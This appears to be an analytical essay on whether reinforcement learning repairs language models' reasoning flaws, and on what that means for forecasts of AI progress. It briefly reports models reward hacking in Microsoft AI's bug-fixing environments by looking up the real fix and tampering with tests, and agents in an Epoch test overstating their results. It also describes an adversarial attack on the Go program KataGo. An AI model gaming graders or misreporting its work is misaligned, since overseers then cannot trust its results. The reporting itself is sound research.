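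A few worked solutions can help a model solve a problem for the first time after every attempt had failed, which gives GRPO something to reinforce. Scores also rose on the AIME and another test, so a little targeted help on some problems spread to other mathematics. Someone who thinks each flaw must be fixed separately could point out that somebody still had to find the limits of the model's ability and target the help there.

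### Problems that stay unlearned

On this account, hard problems go unlearned because the model never produces a correct attempt, and training can build on one once it appears. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many problems that models failed to learn even after producing correct answers. They trained three small models on mathematics and looked at the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model produced correct answers to it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce the role of chance, they counted only problems that met this definition in three separate runs.

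| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct attempt in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The remaining problems behaved differently from run to run. Among those with a consistent result and some correct attempts, roughly half stayed unlearned.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the unlearnable problems failed to improve because correct attempts were too rare. They made sure that every group of eight answers contained exactly one correct answer, reusing earlier correct answers where necessary. The learnable problems still improved, though more slowly than before, and the unlearnable ones still didn't. Using groups of 64 attempts didn't close the gap, and neither did training the model to imitate correct solutions. Loosening the two limits on how far each update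 can move the model also made no difference.

### Gradients that point elsewhere

Chen and colleagues then measured how similarly training on different problems would change the model. For each problem, they calculated the gradient on the model's correct answers, the direction in which training on those answers would push the weights. They compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

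The similarity matters because the model uses the same weights for every problem. When a small training step improves one problem's score, the benefit to another problem is proportional to the dot product of their gradients. If the gradients are equally long and have a similarity of 0.5, a step that raises the first problem's score by one unit raises the other's by about half a unit. At a similarity of 0.02, the other's score rises by about a fiftieth of a unit. The similarity in Cheng and colleagues' theory is the same idea, measured differently.

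Easy problems had very similar gradients, so training on any of them helped with the others. Unlearnable problems had little in common with the rest of the training set or even with one another. This explains why training on other problems didn't help with them, but it explains less well why training on them directly also failed.

Flawed reasoning behind correct answers may be part of the reason. In one example, a model had to find the volume of a region in space. It treated the region as a square, gave two corners negative coordinates, which the problem ruled out, and still arrived at the right answer, 32. When GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind correct answers, it gave much lower marks on the unlearnable problems. Rewarding a correct answer reached by accident reinforces steps that won't work next time, even on the same problem.

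Chen and colleagues also tried training on related problems. For each unlearnable problem, GPT-5 wrote five new ones solvable by the same strategy and also broke the original into easier parts. The models learned the easier parts well but improved only slightly on the originals, and their scores on separate test problems soon stopped rising. Even the problems written to share a strategy had gradients unlike those of the originals, so problems that seem related to a person or to GPT-5 may not be related for the model being trained.

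For isolated flaws, this is hard to explain on any of the views. Other training won't reduce a flaw whose gradient overlaps with nothing else, which counts against the fill-in view. On the patch view, training on the flaw or its close relatives should work, but here it mostly didn't. When Chen and colleagues trained for longer, scores on some unlearnable problems suddenly improved, but scores on the separate test problems fell at the same time. That looks like memorisation, which would let a model answer a famous question correctly without fixing the underlying weakness.

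Changing the model before reinforcement learning looks more promising. Chen and colleagues studied two versions of a Llama model mid-trained on 20 billion tokens and found that the gradients of hard problems were more similar to those of other problems than in the original Llama. They didn't test whether the hard problems then became learnable, but Zhang and colleagues found that earlier training determines what reinforcement learning can add.

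The largest of these models has 3 billion parameters, and all the problems are mathematical. A larger model may represent more problems in related ways and so have fewer outliers. No one has shown that familiar flaws such as the car wash error are outliers. A model that sometimes answers such a question correctly, for a sound reason, is in a much better position to improve with more training than one that reached 32 by accident.

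Researchers could check this on an open-weight model before training it. They would collect simple questions the model often gets wrong, measure how closely each question's gradient matches those of the planned training problems, and use the results to predict which failures will become less common. If the predictions held, developers could tell in advance which flaws more of the same training would repair and which would need new training material.

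## Training skill by skill: how developers widen reinforcement learning

Developers usually build or buy RL environments for the skills they want a model to have, instead of waiting to see which flaws disappear by themselves. They train the model on these environments and add more where it does badly. Some critics take this practice as evidence that language models generalise poorly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the environments to produce general ability once they are varied enough, as varied text did in pretraining. In experiments that vary the number of environments, extra variety usually improves results on unfamiliar tasks, but training directly on a task still helps far more.

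### What an environment contains

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the startups that supply them with training environments. Environments for mathematics and programming came first, and many newer ones teach office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. These startups build copies of Excel, Airbnb or Slack for models to practise in. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, a good copy of Slack may cost $300,000, and a single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

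Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, documents the practice in detail. In one type of environment, the model has to fix a bug in a real piece of software:

| Part | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Task | A description of the bug, and the project's code as it was before anyone fixed it |
| Tools | A command line, and an editor that replaces one piece of text with another |
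| Grader | Tests that failed before the real fix and passed after it, plus tests that passed all along and must still pass |

The model reads files, runs commands and edits the code until it stops using tools or reaches a limit. The grader then runs the tests, and the result becomes the reward for a version of GRPO. To build these environments, Microsoft AI started with 102 million proposed changes to public code and narrowed them to 4.87 million candidates. An AI agent then tried to get each project running. After further checks, 265,617 environments remained.

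Part of Microsoft AI's work was preventing reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. Models searched for the original fix online, found it in the project's stored history, or tampered with the tests. Microsoft AI restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. It fixed each loophole separately, after someone noticed it.

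### Three specialists in one model

To train MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI made three copies of a model that had finished pretraining and mid-training, and used reinforcement learning to turn each into a specialist. One specialised in science, mathematics and competitive programming, another in software work and tool use, and the third in helpfulness and safety. The company then collected good answers, including chains of thought, from all three and trained a single model to imitate them. Of these examples, 56% came from science and programming, 11% from software work and tool use, and 33% from helpfulness and safety. A short final round of reinforcement learning improved safety and style. It had to include some science and programming problems, because without them the model's reasoning slowly got worse.

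Parts of MAI-Thinking-1's training targeted particular flaws. One reward discouraged foreign words in the chain of thought, much as DeepSeek's had. Some tasks offered tools that the model didn't need, because models tend to use tools whenever they can. Like the car wash pairs, these tasks test whether a model can tell when a rule doesn't apply. The honesty training included questions with false premises, similar to the impossible requests in SaliTrap. If MAI-Thinking-1 does well on such requests, that won't be evidence that the flaw faded without targeted training.

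Microsoft AI found that adding science and mathematics problems improved the software specialist, while adding software tasks neither helped nor harmed performance on science and mathematics. It gives no figures for either effect. By contrast, one founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed had the impression that mathematics transfers less well than other subjects.

Two benchmarks give a rough idea of how far the software training reached. Microsoft AI built no environments aimed at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, but MAI-Thinking-1 still scored 46.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4%, although the two models were almost level on SWE-Bench Pro (53.4% for Claude and 52.8% for MAI-Thinking-1), which is much closer to Microsoft's bug-fixing tasks. We would expect this gap if transfer works but direct practice works better. The comparison is loose because Claude's scores come from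 Anthropic, which may have used different settings.

### The argument from developers' spending

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) asked why companies pay for environments that teach Excel or web browsing if their models are close to learning as people do. People don't rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

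Patel illustrated the problem with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. But the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a working day involves a hundred other small judgements. Building a training process for each would cost more than it saved.

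One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend too much on knowledge specific to one company. Still, developers' spending on training for specific skills is weaker evidence of poor transfer than he suggests. A developer has reason to buy direct practice whenever it works better than transfer, even if transfer works fairly well, just as employers train staff who could have worked things out eventually. A developer may also buy an Excel environment to add variety to training rather than to teach Excel.

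Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, was more concerned with how developers choose their environments. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), he described to Patel a familiar problem with programming assistants. The user points out a bug, and the model apologises and fixes it but introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first. Sutskever found this hard to reconcile with the same models' high scores on difficult tests.

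Sutskever offered two possible explanations for the gap between models' test scores and their usefulness. Reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused. Developers may also base training environments on the tests, probably without meaning to, because they want good scores on release day. If models also generalise poorly, their scores will overstate how useful they are. Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but to a greater degree.

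Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, argued in his review of 2025 that models' abilities peak in subjects where a program can check the answers, because RLVR works there. This fits the patch view, but it doesn't rule out slower improvement elsewhere. In a passage that Barber and Denain quote, Karpathy also observed that training on many checkable tasks had led models to develop strategies that look like reasoning, without being taught them directly.

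Jay Kruer makes a more recent version of the case in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, written in September 2026 after OpenAI's agents had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Kruer accepts that developers can now teach a model almost any specific task with a clear measure of success, but argues that models do well only on tasks close to those they trained on, and that small changes lead to failure or reward hacking. Mathematics is the best case, because the theorem already states exactly what counts as success and a proof checker is hard to fool. For most other work, experts would first have to specify success just as exactly, which can take more effort than doing the work. Kruer cites processor design, where engineers who specify and test a chip typically outnumber its designers by about three to one.

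Kruer doesn't measure how quickly performance falls as tasks change. The main evidence is that software firms still employ weak engineers who would score far below the models on benchmarks, but firms could have other reasons for employing them. The point about cost is stronger. If each flaw needs its own environment, and each environment needs scarce experts to build a sound grader, developers will fix flaws slowly outside mathematics and programming.

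### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered the argument about spending in February 2026, when he spoke to Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential*. He compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction didn't make it much better at predicting other text. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web, and general abilities began to appear. For instance, given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could continue the pattern, roughly as if fitting a line, though nobody had trained it to do that.

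According to Amodei, developers are repeating this history with reinforcement learning. They started with mathematics competitions, moved on to programming, and are now adding many other tasks. He said they want a wide range of data "not because we want to cover a specific document or a specific ...", but so that the model generalises. By this reasoning, a company that buys an Excel environment is doing what OpenAI did when it added another website to GPT-2's training text. Amodei also reported that training on tasks that can be checked automatically was already improving models on tasks that can't. He was slightly less sure about the latter, and said the improvement might not reach all of them.

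Amodei's company depends on this approach, but his argument doesn't rest on his authority, because pretraining did work this way. The analogy is weakest on the supply of training data. As Sutskever pointed out, developers didn't have to choose data for pretraining because they could use everything, whereas somebody has to design each environment. Text from the web also covers most of what people write about, including subjects no developer would think of, while a collection of environments covers what developers considered worth paying for, which probably doesn't include subjects such as toddlers in fiction or jackets left in closets.

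Amodei didn't say how many environments it would take, so any failure to generalise can be attributed to too little variety. But researchers can measure whether results on unfamiliar tasks improve as developers add environments.

### Adding environments and testing on new ones

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments that each generate unlimited problems, such as sorting a list or solving a sudoku. Whenever a model solved 90% of an environment's hardest problems, the environment raised the difficulty. The researchers set aside 50 environments for testing and trained four small models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. All four models did better on the 50 unseen environments with each larger training collection. Even one environment supplies unlimited problems, so the improvement came from variety rather than from more problems.

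Zeng and colleagues then took a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of ordinary RLVR. About 1,100 more hours on all 400 environments raised its average score on six outside tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Another 3,600 hours on its original problems raised the average by only 0.49. Per hour, the gain from the new environments was more than 20 times as large. Some of that advantage may come from the adjustable difficulty, but the result is good evidence that wider training can help after further training on the original problems has stopped working.

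The gain is still small compared with what direct training can do. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. These are the changes in its score, in percentage points:

| Training environment | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
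| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The model gained an average of 41 points in the environments it trained on and 3.4 points in others. Gains carried over more between related environments. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07, because the model learned to search for the important details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. If so, training created a new flaw, as mathematics training did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

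Larger collections of environments usually help, but modestly. *ToolVerse* (2026) reports that going from 100 environments to 422 raised scores on one outside test of tool use from 35.00% to 37.50%, and on another from 27.33% to 32.37%. In *EnvScaler* (2026), where models learned by imitation, the first 20 environments brought the largest improvement. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, but on weak evidence. Going from 50 environments to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten.

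Adding more environments can make results worse. For agents that work with images, *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) reports that the success rate in unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. The number of examples per environment stayed the same, so less practice in each one can't explain the fall. Training on a selected subset of the environments gave better results than training on the full set, and used less than a fifth of the data.

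The choice of environments therefore matters as well as the number. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on eight kinds of command-line task. Training on four kinds worked as well overall as training on all eight, and even training on two improved results on some of the others. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on 20,000 programming problems of four kinds improved mathematics results more than training on 20,000 of one kind. These results fit the idea from Pang and Wang's experiment that problems belong to the same family if they reward the same method.

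Some habits that a model learns in one area don't seem to carry over to others. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) examines agents that come across useful information but fail to act on it. Training in one area didn't correct this in another. However, the agents learned by imitation, which generally transfers less well than reinforcement learning.

These experiments favour the middle possibility. Training on varied tasks does transfer, mostly to tasks that need similar methods. Almost all the unseen tasks were puzzles or tool use with checkable results, so the experiments don't show whether variety would help with a question like the car wash one. Amodei could also object that a few hundred environments are closer in variety to the fiction GPT-1 was trained on than to the web. Microsoft AI had hundreds of thousands, but most were for one kind of work, fixing software.

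### Guessing, and what the reward encourages

Some flaws may depend more on how developers set the rewards than on how widely they train. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. The firm measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. Its article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

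All four are among the strongest models available, so general ability can't explain such a wide range. Astra even beat Gemini 4 Carbon on the elementary questions in Humanity's First Exam. The comparison is imperfect because the models ran at different effort settings and each rate covers a different set of missed questions, but those differences don't justify dismissing a gap between 4% and 59%.

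The reward explains how such a gap could arise. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect p − c(1 − p) points from a guess, so guessing pays only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With the simple rewards described earlier, c is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. If c is 1, guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and if c is 4, only above 80%. Microsoft AI used a scheme of this kind for MAI-Thinking-1. Confident answers received the highest reward if correct and the largest penalty if wrong, while declining to answer was neutral. A hesitant correct answer received a reduced reward, so that the model wouldn't learn to hedge everything.

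Guessing is only partly a reasoning flaw, since a developer might prefer a model that always tries to answer. But it shows that more reinforcement learning can preserve or even strengthen a bad habit if the reward favours it. The low rates for Google's models suggest that developers can largely remove this habit when they choose to, though we can't tell from the scores whether Google used a penalty like Microsoft's or another method.

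### A blind spot in a Go program

The game of Go offers an older example of what can happen when developers patch a flaw. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, became far stronger than any human player. Researchers then trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker played poorly by normal standards, but it won nearly every game by exploiting KataGo's tendency to treat large ring-shaped groups of stones as safe until it was too late to save them. An amateur player learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help during the games.

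Self-play hadn't corrected KataGo's mistake, presumably because neither side knew how to exploit it. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, and later versions defended much better against the original attack. But when researchers trained new attackers against the improved versions, they found further weaknesses, including variations on the ring. The added training helped less against related attacks than we would expect under the middle possibility.

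The comparison with language models has limits. KataGo practised only one game, so its history can't test Amodei's claim about training on many kinds of task. It also can't reason in words about why a ring of stones might be in danger. The attackers searched for its weaknesses over a huge number of games, whereas people come across the simple failures of language models in ordinary use. The fill-in view is compatible with flaws that are this hard to find. KataGo's history is better evidence that superhuman performance can coexist with a simple flaw, and that fixing the known examples needn't fix the cause.

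### When AI does the patching

In a third possible outcome, each flaw needs its own repair, but AI systems find and repair flaws so quickly that users rarely notice them. Suppose testers discover 20 flaws a month. If each repair takes six months, about 120 known flaws will be unrepaired at any time, compared with about five if each repair takes a week. In everyday use, a model with five known flaws might seem much like one whose flaws had faded by themselves.

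*Agent-World* (2026), by researchers at Renmin University of China and ByteDance, describes a system that builds environments for training an agent and finding its weaknesses. One AI agent collects data on a subject from the web, and another writes tools for working with the data. The system then picks a workable sequence of steps with those tools and writes a request that the steps would satisfy, so it knows the right answer in advance. After training, the system tests the agent on new tasks, identifies where the agent fails and generates more tasks of that kind. Increasing the number of environments from zero to 1,978 raised the average score on parts of three outside benchmarks from 18.4% to 38.5%, though each addition helped less than the one before.

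AI can also make existing tasks harder, which can give a model that has nearly mastered them new failures to learn from. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that doing so cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one benchmark from 91.24 to 35.44. Training other models to imitate successful work on the harder tasks raised their scores on three benchmarks by about ten points more than training on the original tasks did.

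This kind of automation can produce poor environments. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading models write environments in 2025, but the results included ambiguous questions and unreliable graders, so the team wrote all 400 by hand. AI-built environments have since become useful, but their quality varies. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used one language model to simulate the environments in which another trained. The second model's score on one test rose from 47.9 to 55.0 when the simulator had been trained for the job, but was almost unchanged, at 47.8, when the simulator was a general-purpose model. *Agent-World* kept any tool that passed more than half of its own tests, so it could have kept tools that often give wrong results.

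The harder problem is noticing a flaw. An automated system can catch an agent that books a flight but forgets to update the calendar, because it can inspect the calendar. No such check exists for the example of Sotala's fictional toddler. Another model could judge the answer, but it might have the same blind spot or make its own mistakes, as GPT-5.4 did when it graded the car wash pairs with misleading instructions.

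Repairs can also damage other abilities, as when training on BabyAI made a model worse at shopping, so a fast repair system would have to keep retesting everything it had already fixed. It could also repair a flaw only after the flaw had caused a failure. This matters little for routine office work, where thousands of earlier attempts will have exposed most of the problems, but it matters much more when a model works alone on something new, because the flaw may first appear in the work itself.

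## What each answer implies for forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress extend a trend in tasks that models can already do, so they depend on how far that trend applies to other tasks. The best-known trend comes from METR, which measures the time horizons of AI models, mostly on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. This horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

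That is a tenfold increase each year. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027, and 27,000 hours, more than 13 working years, in November 2029. All three views on reasoning flaws are compatible with fast growth on METR's main tasks, because a program can grade those tasks and developers train models heavily on similar work. The views differ on how reliable models will become, how soon they will take over whole jobs, and how quickly they will improve at work that no program can grade.

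### What the trend covers

METR gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve relating its success to the time the task took skilled people who were new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore likens a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer. This comparison leaves out the company-specific knowledge that Patel thinks most jobs depend on. METR expects time horizons on other economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

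The growth rate is more certain than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the analysis, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human task times, about as large as the differences between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the same factor applies to the latest figure of 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

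Multiplying the time horizon by ten doesn't always take the same amount of improvement, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early part of the trend look more impressive than it was, but the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

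If the fill-in view is right, growth like this should spread to benchmarks that developers don't train for. If the patch view is right, those benchmarks should lag until developers target them, then jump. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, whose setup recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. This favours the patch view or the middle possibility, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data and could easily have missed a change.

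### From half the time to almost always

Much useful work needs a success rate far above 50%. Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one rate into another. In the model described by Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

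where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Each additional h halves the chance of success. Rearranging gives t = h × log₂(1/p), so a 27-hour horizon at 50% implies 27 × 0.322, or about 8.7 hours, at 80%. At 99% it implies 27 × 0.0145, or about 23 minutes.

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than this. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, where the formula gives 44 minutes. METR's figures for o3 were 92 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, where the formula gives 30. If the latest models show the same ratios, their 80% horizon is about five or six hours. METR reads its 80% figures from a fitted curve, so they depend partly on the curve's shape.

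In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant rate and accepted a reanalysis in which the chance of failure per minute falls as the task continues. The formula becomes p = 2^(−(t/h)^k), with k at about 0.6 for most models. A k of 1 would give the constant rate. For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on tasks longer than the horizon and less on shorter ones.

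Fixed gaps cause a different problem. Suppose 3% of tasks, whatever their length, contain something the model always gets wrong, and the constant rate applies to the others. The model's success rate can then never exceed 97%. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the three assumptions give these results:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | Constant rate plus 3% fixed gaps |
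|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | No task is short enough |

The gaps hardly affect the 80% horizon, so a forecaster who looked only at the 50% and 80% horizons could miss them. A horizon ten times longer wouldn't narrow them. METR's curve can't show that the gaps keep success below 100%, because the curve always approaches 100% on short tasks.

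METR has evidence that failures cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have had the same result six times in a row on only about 3% of tasks. Errors in Humanity's First Exam clustered too. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so the third that GPT-5 always failed may have been too hard for it. But a mixture of easy tasks and tasks that are too hard would also make the average failure rate appear to fall with length, as in Ord's revised formula.

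METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. It expects high-reliability horizons to grow at a similar pace to the others. The fill-in view also predicts this, since the gaps would shrink as general ability rises. On the patch view, the 50% horizon could keep doubling while the 99% horizon stayed near zero on any set of tasks that included unfamiliar ones. The middle possibility predicts that high reliability will come first in areas with many training environments, such as software, and later elsewhere.

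### The part of a job that stays with people

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI can do all but one hour of it. Even if AI finishes its part instantly, the job still takes an hour, so it can go at most ten times faster. In general, if a share s of the work stays with people at its old speed and AI does the rest a times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/a)

| Share left to people | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instant |
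|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people still do 10% of the work, making AI 100 times faster at the rest instead of 10 times raises the overall speed-up from 5.3 times to 9.2 times. Also cutting the human share to 1% raises it to 50 times. Employers can partly get around this limit by reorganising the work, dropping a step or hiring more people for the slow part.

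Unpredictable flaws require more human work than known ones. A company that knows its agents can't judge page layouts can give that task to a designer, but if it doesn't know where the next mistake will be, somebody has to check everything. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, the speedup is again limited to tenfold, even when AI does every task.

Tests on whole jobs show that models still fall short on a large share of the work. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A month later, Hong tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's combined benchmark index,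 and found that none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Epoch is one small organisation, and meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't necessarily save 65% of the working time, because correcting the rest might take minutes or mean starting again.

If the fill-in view is right, the share of work done by people should shrink in most office jobs at about the same time, and people should be able to check models' work less as the models improve. If the patch view is right, companies will automate many separate tasks over the next three years but few entire jobs, because each job will have its own remaining flaws that someone must find and fix. If the middle possibility is right, the first whole jobs to be automated will be those where the same methods work for most of the tasks, as in routine programming.

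### AI research as a test case

AI research matters most to forecasters, because automating it could speed up everything else. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents succeeded on 79% of the training-run monitoring tasks researchers gave them, but only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October, success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so some of the gain may come from choosing tasks better.

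These figures allow a rough test of the reliability formulas, taking three and six hours as the midpoints of the two ranges. With a constant failure rate, 46% success at three hours implies 21% at six, well below the reported 35%. Two other explanations fit exactly. The failure rate could fall during the task, with k at about 0.43, which would put the 80% horizon at about ten minutes. Or agents could always fail about 40% of the tasks, whatever their length, and do well on the others. They would then never reach 80% success, however short the tasks. Two data points can't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference between 79% and 25% suggests that the kind of task matters as well as its length.

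*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same report to criticise forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google, roughly 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates converted from the same models' benchmark scores. Real requests are messier than METR's tasks, and some may be impossible or badly explained. Researchers may also try long shots because an attempt takes little effort. The gap therefore overstates how much worse the models are at real work, but forecasters predicting the models' effect on a company should still use figures from inside companies where they exist.

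Inventing a method is harder to automate than running experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to find a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and that the models hadn't seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The agents' write-ups overstated these results. The test covered only one method, and Epoch chose one that had already succeeded. Most human researchers given the same problem would probably fail to match it too.

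METR's tasks that need judgement gave similar results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks. The fill-in view predicts this improvement, while the patch view can explain it only if developers have found ways to reward such work, perhaps by using other models as judges. If the patch view is right and developers haven't found such ways, AI will still be poor at choosing research questions in three years, however long its time horizon is.

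So far this unevenness hasn't stopped AI from speeding up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, probably mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic had the majority of the most informative evidence removed from the published version, and METR notes that much of that evidence could be read in several ways. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Even if that 26% took no time, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times, so AI must also be helping with the work that people lead, unless some of the acceleration has other causes.

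A twofold speed-up requires removing only half of the working time, but a tenfold speed-up requires removing 90%, including much of the work that agents now do badly. The acceleration at Anthropic is therefore strong evidence that uneven AI can be very useful, but weak evidence about whether the last tenth of the work will be easy to automate.

### Are better environments already part of the trend?

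In September 2025, some people expected progress to jump once AI companies replaced their poor RL environments with good ones. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. Greenblatt thought better environments would be an important source of progress, but argued that they had already contributed to the existing trend. A steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which feels like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and progress would slow down without new ones. A forecaster who raises a forecast above the trend to account for the next advance is therefore counting that advance twice.

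One objection was that companies had only just begun to improve their RL environments. Greenblatt replied that the effort would be diverted from other work that was nearly as productive, so the net gain would be modest. Another objection was that AI would soon build its own environments. Greenblatt agreed that this could eventually accelerate progress, but expected the effect to grow gradually, starting with AI helping people build them. A reader thought companies would need about two years to get RLVR working well, which would put the benefits in 2026 and 2027.

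Greenblatt forecast that, if the trend held, AI would within three years complete half of easily checked, self-contained tasks that take a month. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, that implies a doubling about every 5.8 months and a horizon of around 13 hours by now, but METR's figure is 27 hours. At the current pace, models would reach a month of work, about 167 hours, in September 2027, a year earlier than Greenblatt expected.

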